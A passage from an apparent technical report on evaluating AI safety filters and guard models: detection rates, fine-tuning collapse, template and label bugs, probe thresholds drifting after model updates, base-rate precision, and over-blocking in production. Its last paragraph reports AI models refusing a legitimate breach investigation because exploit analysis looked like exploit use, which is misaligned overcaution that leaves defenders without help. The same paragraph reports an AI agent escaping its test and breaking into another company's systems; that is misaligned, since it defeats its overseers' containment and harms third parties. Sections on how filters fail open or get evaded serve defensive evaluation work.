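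The repair also raised the pass rate on the hard benign items in PINT, Lakera's collection of attacks and harmless texts, from 87.9% to 91.2%. Li and Liu didn't choose those items for their trigger words, so the improvement isn't limited to sentences built like NotInject's.

The number of harmless sentences matters too. Li and Liu tried three amounts:

| Harmless sentences generated | NotInject blocked | Attacks caught | d′ |
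|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 76.0% | 1.07 |
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% | 1.89 |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% | 2.01 |

The last column, calculated from the other two rates, shows that the first 1,000 sentences improved the separation between attacks and NotInject. The next 1,000 mostly made the filter more permissive. They raised d′ by only 0.12 but raised the criterion c, which is higher when a filter blocks less, from 0.20 to 0.45. The pass rate on ordinary benign texts hardly changed, so the operator would lose six points of catch rate for little gain outside the hard benign set. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it had the best average on these same tests, so the published result somewhat overstates the filter's performance.

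They also tried an existing method for suppressing shortcuts, which penalises a model's reliance on suspicious words. It raised the NotInject pass rate to 86.7%, almost as high as with their own method, but reduced the catch rate from 76.0% to 65.5%. Words such as "ignore" are evidence of an attack, and a filter trained to disregard them loses that evidence. The added sentences instead trained the filter to use the rest of the text as well as these words.

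### Fine-tuning a guard model on harmless data

A guard model can lose its ability to judge content after its developer has finished building it. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, to imitate a company adapting a guard to its own field. The data contained nothing intended to weaken the guards. Training went through the examples three times, in fewer than 200 updates.

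Hossain and colleagues then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for keywords. They counted each output as a refusal, a harmful answer, or "ambiguous" if it matched neither. The last column of the table gives the result of a protective training method they designed.

| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Ambiguous before | Ambiguous after | Refusals with protection |
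|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% | 25% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% | 20% |

Granite Guardian went from 17 refusals to none, and the keyword search found no verdict in any of its outputs. A live system using the guard would therefore allow all of these prompts or block all of them, depending on how its code handles missing verdicts. The keyword test included no benign prompts, but if fine-tuning made the guard's outputs equally unreadable on those, the system would allow or block them too.

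A fall from 17 refusals to none is too large to be chance, even with only 20 prompts. The cause is less clear. Hossain and colleagues argue that a guard model stores the difference between harmful and benign prompts in a few directions of its activations, so training that disturbs those directions destroys the distinction. They found that the distance between the guard's average activations for harmful and benign prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00.

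A distance of zero fits the study's explanation, but a numerical failure could also produce it. Three other measures, including the similarity between the guard's activations before and after fine-tuning, were also zero. All four would be zero if the fine-tuned guard's final activations were zero for every prompt, which can happen when a calculation breaks down. The study reports one result for each model and condition, so it doesn't show whether another run would end the same way. The filter would be useless in either case, but how often we should expect fine-tuning to cause this depends on which explanation is right.

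The results for the other two guards are harder to use because keyword scoring doesn't suit them. Meta's instructions tell Llama Guard to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, to list the categories of harm. Such answers contain no refusal phrase, which probably explains why 90% of Llama Guard's outputs were scored as ambiguous before any fine-tuning. Its rise from one refusal to three is therefore not a reliable measure of its catch rate. WildGuard's fall from seven refusals to one is more worrying, though 13 of its 20 outputs were ambiguous at the start.

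WildGuard also did worse on a second test, in which Hossain and colleagues gave it prompts from four collections of attacks and had Llama Guard judge its replies. The share of replies judged harmful rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. This test measures how WildGuard answers prompts, not whether it labels them correctly, so it is indirect evidence of how well it works as a filter.

The protective method adds a penalty during training whenever the guard's activations move along the directions that separated harmful from benign prompts. The penalty is larger for directions with large activations, and it grows when the new task conflicts with the penalty. With this method, Granite Guardian kept 15 of its 17 refusals, although it gave one harmful answer.

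Alpaca's examples train a model to answer instructions and contain no safety verdicts. A developer adapting a guard to medicine or law could instead train it on labelled requests from that field, with answers in the guard's own format. The study didn't test this, so it shows only that fine-tuning on the wrong kind of data can destroy a guard.

### Faults in the code around the model

A filter with good weights can still give every input the same verdict if a program feeds it text incorrectly or misreads its answer. The documented cases are mostly bug reports on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They rarely include rates, but they show that these mistakes happen even in official code.

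A guard model takes its input in a fixed template containing the instructions, the list of harm categories and the conversation. In *Given example code results in S1*, the user MarktHart reported that Llama Guard 2, run with its official example code, labelled the harmless sample conversation as violent crime. The developers reproduced the fault and traced it to the way the example built the prompt. MarktHart also got the correct verdict after switching the model to a different number format. This changes a model's calculations only slightly, so the malformed prompt had probably left the score close to the threshold.

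A template error can also make a filter too permissive. In jamie-de's *Seems not working correctly?*, a user of Llama Guard 3 complained that requests such as how to make bombs all came back as "safe". The rare "unsafe" verdicts came with categories that made no sense. The user later found they hadn't applied the template correctly.

Some template errors are hard to notice because the guard still returns well-formed verdicts. Meta's template has a field that sets whether the guard judges the user's message or the AI system's. The prompt must leave out the system's answer when a developer checks a request, but include both the request and the answer when they check an answer. If a developer reused the request-checking code on answers without changing the field, the guard would judge the request a second time and miss harmful answers to innocent-looking questions.

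Swapped labels have a more predictable effect. If a program treats "harmful" as "benign" and the reverse, a filter's catch rate changes from H to 1 − H and its false-block rate from F to 1 − F. With its labels swapped, the working filter would catch 20% of harmful items and block 95% of benign ones. In live traffic, where most requests are benign, this looks like an always-block filter. But Youden's J distinguishes the two, since it is 0 for always-block and −0.75 for the swapped filter. A strongly negative J means the scores separate the classes well and only the labels are wrong.

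telelvis, in *false positive*, describes a case of confused labels. The user asked a jailbreak detector from the company Katanemo to judge a request for a customer support representative, and it returned "INJECTION" with a score of 0.9997. Katanemo replied that the model was actually classifying the request as benign, apologised for the confusing labels and updated them. Anyone who had taken the label at face value would have blocked the request.

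Label names differ between filters, so a rule written for one can fail with another. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *injec guard* describes code that passes a text unless the predicted class is "injection", which is correct for InjecGuard. But Prompt Guard 2 calls its classes LABEL_0 and LABEL_1, with LABEL_1 meaning malicious, as *Prompt Guard 2* explains. If a developer used the InjecGuard rule with Prompt Guard 2, every text would pass because neither class is named "injection". Mozilla.ai avoids this by checking Prompt Guard 2's class number instead.

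A filter can also fail because it never receives the harmful part of an item. InjecGuard reads at most 512 tokens, and the published example for running it truncates longer texts. Suppose the working filter had the same limit, and attackers hid short instructions at random places in documents of 10,000 tokens. About 5% of the attacks would be in the part it reads. If it caught 80% of those and blocked 5% of the rest by mistake, its catch rate would be about 9%, barely above its false-block rate of 5%.

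Truncation can make a filter return the same verdict for every message. If a filter reads only the first 512 tokens of its input, and an application puts the same 600 tokens of instructions before each user's message, the filter never reads the message. Testing the filter on short prompts without those instructions wouldn't reveal the problem.

In the closest reported case, *Cannot produce correct output for images Llama Guard 3 11B vision*, a user reports that Llama Guard labeled images "unsafe" when run locally but always returned "safe" when run through a program that serves models over a network. Another user guessed that the program lacked the code needed to process images for this series of models. If so, the model received only the text of the conversation, and "safe" may have been a reasonable label for that text.

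### Thresholds that stay fixed while the model changes

A probe reads another model's activations, so replacing that model can change the probe's scores even if the probe stays the same. Shire and Kim measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they replaced the underlying model with a later version and left the probes and thresholds unchanged.

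The main results cover 16 updates to publicly available models from families such as Mistral, Llama and Qwen. Two updates were tested on two datasets, which makes 18 cases. Shire and Kim say that a probe fails closed if its false-block rate at least doubles, and fails open if the rate falls to half or less. By this definition, ten cases failed closed, one failed open and seven stayed within the limits. The most extreme changes in each direction both involved Mistral 7B:

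| Update | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to first chat version | 1.01% → 15.12% | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| First chat version to second | about 1% → 0.06% | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases. A developer who checked the probes with it after each update would have seen nothing wrong, even when the catch rate had halved.

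A bell curve shows how this can happen. Suppose benign scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ. To flag 1% of them, the developer puts the threshold at μ + 2.33σ. If an update then raises every score by δ standard deviations, the threshold is only 2.33 − δ standard deviations above the new mean, and the false-block rate becomes

F = 1 − Φ(2.33 − δ).

For δ = 1.3 this is 1 − Φ(1.03), or about 15%, which matches the largest rise. AUROC stays the same, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. The next table applies the formula to a filter with the working filter's separation and a threshold that initially blocks 1% of benign items.

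| Shift in scores (standard deviations) | Benign blocked | Harmful caught |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.001% | 3% |
| −1 | 0.04% | 20% |
| 0 | 1% | 56% |
| +1 | 9% | 88% |
| +1.3 | 15% | 93% |
| +2 | 37% | 98% |
| +4 | 95% | almost 100% |

None of the 18 cases reached the extremes of this table, but some groups of prompts came closer. Shire and Kim also tested the probes on XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words. A probe on one middle layer flagged 5% of these prompts with Mistral's base model and 48% after the update to its first chat version.

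The catch rates in the two Mistral cases are also consistent with a shift in scores. In the first, benign scores rose by about 1.3 standard deviations, and the increase in the catch rate from 39.6% to 79.1% corresponds to a rise of about 1.1 standard deviations in harmful scores. In the second, both groups fell by a little under one standard deviation. AUROC barely changed because the harmful and benign scores moved together.

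Updates can change the spread of the scores as well as their mean. If the benign standard deviation grows by half and the mean stays put, the false-block rate rises from 1% to about 6%. In general, with a new mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the old threshold T,

F = 1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁).

Shire and Kim tested whether these two changes explain the results by shifting and stretching the old scores to match the new mean and spread. For 63 combinations of an update and a layer, they recorded their predictions before seeing the scores. The predicted change in the false-block rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change for 90.5% of these combinations, compared with 73% using the shift alone. For the 22 combinations where the rate had really changed, the figures were 77% and 41%, so including the spread improved the predictions most in those cases.

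Safety training on the underlying model can shift the probe's scores more than general training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to answer safely. At the worst-affected layer, the probe then flagged 21 times its target share of benign prompts. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it flagged 1.6 times the target share at its worst-affected layer. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training may move the model's representations of benign prompts towards the region that the probe associates with harm. Each result comes from a single training run.

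The study doesn't establish how often updates make filters fail in general. Eight of the ten cases that failed closed came from its first phase, in which most updates turned a base model into a chat model. The chat models in that phase received plain text without their usual template, which may itself have changed the scores. The second phase used templates and mostly compared successive chat models, and only three of its nine cases failed in either direction. All the models were small, with at most nine billion parameters. Only one case failed open, which is too few to estimate how often that happens.

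### Checking and resetting a threshold without new labels

The developer can detect most of these shifts with the benign prompts used to set the threshold. After an update, they run the stored prompts through the new model and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the probe's scores. They then use the bell-curve formula to estimate the false-block rates before and after the update, and the check raises an alarm if the rate has at least doubled or halved. The prompts need no new labels because they are already known to be benign.

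Shire and Kim compared this check with others on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. "Damaged" means that the actual false-block rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
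| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The last check has nearly the same fault as the always-block filter, since it raises an alarm after almost half of the harmless updates. The distribution of scores can change while the share above the threshold stays about the same.

Counting the stored prompts directly works about as well as the estimate and doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. It still makes mistakes because a target of 1% leaves few prompts to count. With 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so a few unusual prompts can noticeably shift it.

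If the rate has moved, the developer can reset the threshold to the score that 1% of the stored prompts now reach. In all nine cases of the first phase, this brought the average false-block rate on other benign prompts to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. Resetting the threshold requires running 1,000 prompts through the new model once and leaves the probe unchanged. The stored prompts must resemble the traffic the developer set the threshold for. Both the prompts and the update must be protected from tampering, because an attacker who controls either can make the filter miss harmful prompts.

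Resetting the threshold restores the false-block rate but not necessarily the catch rate. In the Mistral case with the largest rise, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% afterwards with the old threshold, and 35.1% with the new one. Most of the apparent improvement had come from blocking more of everything. A developer can't detect the 4.5-point drop from the original catch rate with benign prompts alone, and needs to keep some labelled harmful prompts and score them again.

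## How the share of harmful traffic changes what the scores mean

In many test sets for safety filters, at least half of the items are harmful, while in live traffic the share is often below 1%. A filter with the same catch rate and false-block rate in both settings can therefore block mostly harmful items in the test but almost entirely harmless ones in live traffic.

### From two rates to precision

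Let p be the base rate, H the catch rate and F the false-block rate. A share Hp of all requests are harmful and blocked, and a share F(1 − p) are benign and blocked. Precision, the share of blocked requests that are harmful, is therefore

precision = Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)].

Suppose the working filter, which catches 80% of harmful items and blocks 5% of benign ones, receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful:

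| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful requests | 800 | 200 |
| 999,000 benign requests | 49,950 | 949,050 |

Only 800 of the 50,750 requests the filter blocks are harmful, so its precision is 1.6%. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| Base rate | Working filter's precision | Always-block filter's precision | Working filter's wrong blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
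| 50% | 94% | 50% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 64% | 10% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 14% | 1% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 62 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.01% | 625 |

Comparing a filter's precision with the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful, helps show whether it blocks indiscriminately. A filter that blocks everything has a precision equal to the base rate. If that rate is 0.1%, a filter with 1.6% precision is about 16 times as likely to be right when it blocks something, even though 1.6% may look low.

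When harm is rare, precision is roughly p × H/F, where p is the share of harmful traffic, H is the catch rate and F is the false-block rate. Lowering the false-block rate can improve precision far more than raising the catch rate. Raising the working filter's catch rate from 80% to 100% would lift its precision from 1.6% to 2.0%, while halving its false-block rate would lift it to 3.1%. The filter would need a false-block rate of 0.08% for half of its blocks to be right.

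### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this point about programs that watch computer systems for break-ins. In its example, a small site logs a million records each day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector catches every trace, its false-alarm rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real.

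The catch rate affects precision much less than the false-alarm rate does. At the lower false-alarm rate, a detector that catches 70% of the traces instead of all of them still has a precision of 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit what such a detector can do, and doubted that real detectors could reach a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions. He acknowledges that the base rate in this example is an assumption. The target is still demanding today. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which shows only that its false-block rate was at most about 50 in 100,000.

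Axelsson also expected low precision to lower the catch rate in practice, because a security officer who sees mostly false alarms soon learns to ignore all alarms. The same applies to a safety filter if people review what it flags. Automatic blocking doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention, but the filter's operator may come under pressure to switch it off.

At base rates this low, the absence of an alarm adds little information about whether a request is safe. In the example with a million requests, 99.98% of what the working filter passes is benign, compared with 99.9% for the always-allow filter. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that 99.9% of the requests its product lets through are safe, even if the product did nothing.

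### One detector at three base rates

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to systems meant to stop fraud by faked voice or video calls. Its example has 100,000 interactions. The first three rows describe one defence, which stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions proceed, and the last row describes a better one.

| Base rate | Legitimate interactions passed | Attacks stopped | Legitimate interactions disrupted | Precision |
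|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 900 of 1,000 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90 of 100 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90 of 100 | 100 | 47.4% |

The defence's AUROC would be the same in the first three rows. In the last row, cutting wrong interventions tenfold almost exactly makes up for a tenfold drop in the base rate.

The numbers are hypothetical, but the advice Ho and colleagues draw from them is sound. Operators rarely know the base rate exactly, so evaluators should report precision across a plausible range of base rates. They should also report precision separately for groups whose base rates differ, such as callers requesting different actions. Operators can also raise the base rate by checking only interactions that lead to a high-value decision. For a filter on an AI agent, that could mean checking commands that delete files or send data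 and skipping those that only read.

### Base rates in real AI traffic

Published measurements of the harmful share of chatbot traffic range from several percent to about one in ten thousand. Two of them come from public collections of conversations. *WildChat*, which Cunningham and colleagues used to set a threshold, contains logs from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their conversations. The *WildChat* paper (2024) reports how many of their messages two automatic detectors flagged as toxic. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues ran the same two detectors for *ShareChat* (2025) on conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly.

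Two other measurements come from AI companies' own traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many messages show signs of a mental health emergency. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations by whether they could leave users with false beliefs or make them act against their own values.

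| Source | Traffic | Harm counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildChat* | Free ChatGPT access, from April 2023 | Toxic, according to Detoxify | 8.12% of user messages |
| *WildChat* | The same | Toxic, according to OpenAI Moderation | 6.05% of user messages |
| Yan and colleagues | Publicly shared chats, April 2023 to October 2025 | Toxic, according to Detoxify | 4.1% of user messages |
| Yan and colleagues | The same | Toxic, according to OpenAI Moderation | 2.9% of user messages |
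| *Who's in Charge?* | Claude.ai, 12 to 19 December 2025 | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, October 2025 | Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% of messages |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% of messages |

The figures vary mainly because their sources define "harm" differently. In *WildChat*, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's detector flagged were sexual. That leaves about 0.7% of all user messages flagged only for other reasons, and an operator who permits sexual content should start from that lower figure. The rows from OpenAI and Claude.ai mostly describe users who may be in danger themselves, and don't show how often people ask for help hurting others.

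The measured share of harmful traffic also depends on the detector. Detoxify and OpenAI's service each flagged thousands of *WildChat* messages that the other passed, and both flagged only 3.73% of all messages. The share varies with the population too. In Yan and colleagues' data, the share that OpenAI's detector flagged ranged from 1.3% on Perplexity, which people use mainly for search, to 4.0% on Grok. People also choose which conversations to share, and probably leave out many they want to keep private.

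Finally, the rate of harmful traffic depends on whether it is measured per message or per user. OpenAI found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent among 0.15% of weekly users, three times the share of messages with any sign of suicidal thoughts. The rate per message applies to a filter that judges single messages, and the rate per user applies to a system that suspends accounts.

Only rough counts exist for the most dangerous requests. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* cites a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by then, according to Yan and colleagues, so 700 people making such requests would be about one user in a million. The true number could be much higher, because the count covers only the people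 OpenAI noticed.

### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

Every percentage in the table rests on what a detector flagged, and a detector's flags include its mistakes. If q is the share of traffic that a filter flags, then

q = Hp + F(1 − p).

Axelsson uses the same sum for the total probability of an alarm. Solving it for p gives

p = (q − F) / (H − F),

which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction. They use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The working filter flags 5.075% of the million requests, so the formula gives (5.075% − 5%)/75% = 0.1%, which is correct.

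The estimate of p is correct only because the example assumes that F is known exactly. Suppose a developer has measured a false-block rate of 5.0%, but the true rate on live traffic is 5.1%. The estimate of p is then 0.23%, more than twice the true value. If the true rate is 4.9%, the estimate is −0.03%, which is impossible. To measure F to within a tenth of a percentage point, the developer would need about 180,000 benign test items that resemble live traffic. With 1,000 benign items, the uncertainty in p is nearly two percentage points either way.

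The correction becomes less accurate as the catch rate H and the false-block rate F approach each other, because dividing by H − F magnifies every error. For the working filter, a one-point error in the flag rate becomes an error of 1.3 points in p. NeMo Guardrails, as Yang configured it for the AgentTrust test, had an H − F of only 0.016, so a one-point error would become about 62 points. If the two rates are equal, the flag rate is the same at every base rate and the formula requires dividing by zero. Operators therefore can't use a one-sided filter's block count to estimate how much harmful traffic there is.

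The same problem affects the rarest categories in the table. The classifier behind *Who's in Charge?* was within one severity level of human raters in over 95% of cases. But if it rated one in 2,000 milder conversations as severe, those mistakes would amount to 0.05% of traffic, about two thirds of the reported 0.076%. The reported figure could also be too low, because the first screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its own figures significantly.

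Reading a sample of the blocked requests works better. The share of them that are harmful is the filter's precision on live traffic, and

p = precision × q / H.

If people read 1,000 of the working filter's 50,750 blocked requests, they should find about 16 harmful ones. That puts p between roughly 0.06% and 0.16%, a far narrower range than the Rogan–Gladen correction gives with 1,000 benign test items. The method doesn't use F, but it does rely on the catch rate from the test set, H, so it will underestimate p if real attackers evade the filter more often than test items do. Precision times the flag rate, here 0.08%, gives a lower bound on p that doesn't depend on H. An always-allow filter has no blocked requests to read, so the operator has to sample ordinary traffic, where only about one request in 1,000 is harmful.

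### Which false-block rate to use

Precision depends on the false-block rate, F, as much as on the base rate, so an evaluator has to measure F on benign items like those in live traffic. A hard benign set usually overstates F, so Ho and colleagues advise measuring F on the application's own benign traffic or adjusting it to match that traffic.

The live false-block rate is an average over the kinds of benign requests, weighted by how common each is. Suppose a filter blocks 5% of ordinary benign requests and 40% of hard ones, and 1% of benign traffic is hard. Then

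F = 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 40% = 5.35%.

With a catch rate of 80% and a base rate of 0.1%, the filter's precision is 1.5%. An evaluator who used the 40% false positive rate from the hard set would calculate a precision of 0.2%, and might discard the filter even though its actual precision is about seven times higher.

Filters sometimes block hard benign prompts only slightly more often than ordinary ones. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 and two other filters on encrypted prompts. Llama Guard blocked 11 of 805 ordinary prompts (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 hard benign ones (2.2%), a difference that could be chance. It caught an average of 61% of jailbreak attempts across six types of attack. If 0.1% of traffic were harmful, its precision would be 4.3% at the false-block rate for ordinary prompts and 2.7% at the rate for hard benign ones.

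Kumar and colleagues found larger gaps. They report F1 weighted by class size, which on a set with only benign prompts equals 2s/(1 + s), where s is the share passed. Converting their scores back gives these block rates:

| Filter | PHTest (hard benign) | Arena (general requests) | Awesome ChatGPT Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI's small classifier | 31% | 5% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to reason first | 25% | 2% | 5% |
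| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 12% | 10% | 94% |

The last column covers public prompts that Kumar and colleagues included as everyday use. Most tell the chatbot to play a role, as jailbreaks often do, which probably explains why Bedrock blocked nearly all of them. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing product, but their own classifier also did badly on these prompts. So a hard benign set can also understate the false-block rate if an application's users write in a style the set doesn't cover.

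### When a filter beats doing nothing

Even a correct estimate of precision doesn't settle whether a filter is worth running. That also depends on how bad its errors are. Let M be the cost of a miss and B the cost of a wrong block, and ignore the cost of running the filter. The average cost per request is:

| Policy | Average cost per request |
|---|---|
| Always allow | pM |
| Always block | (1 − p)B |
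| Use the filter | p(1 − H)M + (1 − p)FB |

The filter costs less than always allowing if the misses it prevents, pHM, outweigh the wrong blocks it adds, (1 − p)FB. Rearranged, the condition is

H/F > (1 − p)/p × B/M.

Against always blocking, the filter saves (1 − p)(1 − F)B by letting benign requests through and loses p(1 − H)M through misses. It costs less if

(1 − H)/(1 − F) < (1 − p)/p × B/M.

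The right-hand side, R, is the same in both conditions. The filter beats both constant policies if R is between (1 − H)/(1 − F) and H/F. For the working filter, those limits are 0.21 and 16. At a base rate of 0.1%, that filter is worth using if a miss is between 62 and about 4,700 times as bad as a wrong block. The operator should allow everything if misses matter less than that, and block everything if they matter more.

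If a filter's catch rate equals its false-block rate, both limits are 1 and no value of R fits between them. The filter's verdicts carry no information about whether traffic is harmful, so one of the two constant policies, blocking everything or allowing everything, does at least as well regardless of the share of harmful traffic or how serious each kind of error is.

The defence in Ho and colleagues' example stops 90% of attacks and disrupts 1% of legitimate interactions. At a base rate of 0.1%, it is better than allowing everything only if R is below 90, which means a miss must be more than 999/90 = 11.1 times as harmful as a wrong intervention. The defence also makes 11.1 wrong interventions per attack stopped. The two numbers always match, because at the break-even point the harm avoided by stopping one attack equals the harm from the wrong interventions made per attack stopped. Blocking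 everything would be better than using the defence only if a miss were more than about 9,900 times as harmful as a wrong intervention.

### When the best threshold blocks nothing

An operator who can move the threshold should block an item if its features are more than R times as common among harmful items as among benign ones. The table shows the result of this rule at a base rate of 0.1%, for scores that follow bell curves with the working filter's separation (d′ = 2.49).

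| Cost of a miss relative to a wrong block | Harmful caught | Benign blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.003% | 68% |
| 10 | 27% | 0.1% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.5% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 98.5% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 73% | 0.1% |

The first row shows the filter a developer gets by maximising accuracy on live traffic, since accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. This filter misses 94% of harmful requests.

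With real scores, the best threshold can be one that blocks nothing. Bell curves always include a few scores extreme enough to justify a block, but many filters give only a handful of distinct scores. If the working filter returned only "harmful" or "benign", a "harmful" verdict would be 16 times as common for harmful items as for benign ones. That is well below R, which is about 100 when a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong block, so the operator does best to allow everything.

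The filter's evidence is too weak when harm is this rare and the errors are weighted this way. If 10% of the traffic were harmful, R would be 0.9 and the same filter would be well worth using. In LatchBio's biosecurity test, the most accurate threshold for Shieldstral also allowed everything, but for a different reason. Threats made up 33 of the 73 tasks, so R was only 1.2. No threshold on Shieldstral's scores gave even that much evidence, which points to a separation fault.

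*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma for operators. Acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. A system can reduce the consequences of a wrong flag, as in Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, where a flag from the first filter only triggers a second check. Together with newer models and other optimisations, the cascade cut the extra computation by a factor of 5.4.

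A cascade also changes the base rate for the second filter. If the working filter came first, the traffic it flagged and sent to the second filter would be 1.6% harmful instead of 0.1%. A second filter with the same rates would raise precision to 20%, and the two together would catch 64% of harmful requests and block 0.25% of benign ones. This assumes the two filters make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic, since both are likely to flag a harmless question about poisons.

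### Rare harms with high stakes

An operator may accept very low precision if a miss is much worse than a wrong block. Blocking is better than allowing, on average, when the odds that the block is right exceed B/M, the harm of a wrong block divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, a precision just above 0.1% is enough. OpenAI gives the same reason for tolerating false positives when it searches for mental health emergencies, which are so rare that a detector with any useful catch rate may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

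Companies have made this choice for weapons and cyberattacks too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company released the model with a very broad biology filter and refined the filter afterwards. The company argues that the alternative was to hold the model back, which would have denied users every request, not just those about biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and OpenAI accepts some friction for benign users. Without knowing how much of that activity was harmful, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from a higher catch rate and how much from a lower threshold.

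OpenAI also lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, which lowers B and therefore the precision the filter needs. Ho and colleagues similarly argue that more false alarms can be acceptable when an alarm leads to a quick call back before a large transfer than when it cuts off a routine phone call.

The false-block rate still matters when the stakes are high. If one request in a million is a serious attempt to build a weapon, the working filter makes 62,500 wrong blocks for each attempt it catches. With a false-block rate of 0.05%, it would make 625. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a week has a 64% chance of at least one wrong block that week at a false-block rate of 5%, and a 1% chance at 0.05%, if the blocks are independent. In practice they are not, and a biologist may be blocked every day while most other users never notice the filter.

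## Filters that blocked legitimate use in production

In the summer of 2026, the filters on one of the most capable AI models blocked nearly every question about biology, although the model's developer could accurately report that they interrupted fewer than one session in twenty. The developer had chosen those settings deliberately. In other cases, a bad list entry or a faulty file made a filter block harmless items by mistake. In two of those cases, the mistake affected almost everything the filter checked.

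### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, although most requests about biology and chemistry would go to the older model. In August, Anthropic described the launch as having "almost all biology queries blocked".

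Anthropic accepted many false blocks so that it could release Fable 5 quickly. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), its head of product management, Dianne Penn, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the cybersecurity classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of requests that they block even though the requests are probably harmless. A harmful request that an attacker has slightly disguised may still fall in that band. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

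Users soon posted examples of the biology and cybersecurity filters triggering. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in the researcher's newsletter Interconnects, described the filters as "quite sensitive". According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

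Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* ("AI refused to investigate an incident"), cites the official report in describing how safety filters hindered the investigation of a real break-in. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from an internal test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's team tried to reconstruct the attack with AI, but Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit almost like using one. The team finished the job with an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Opus's refusals also show that sending a request to an older model doesn't always help.

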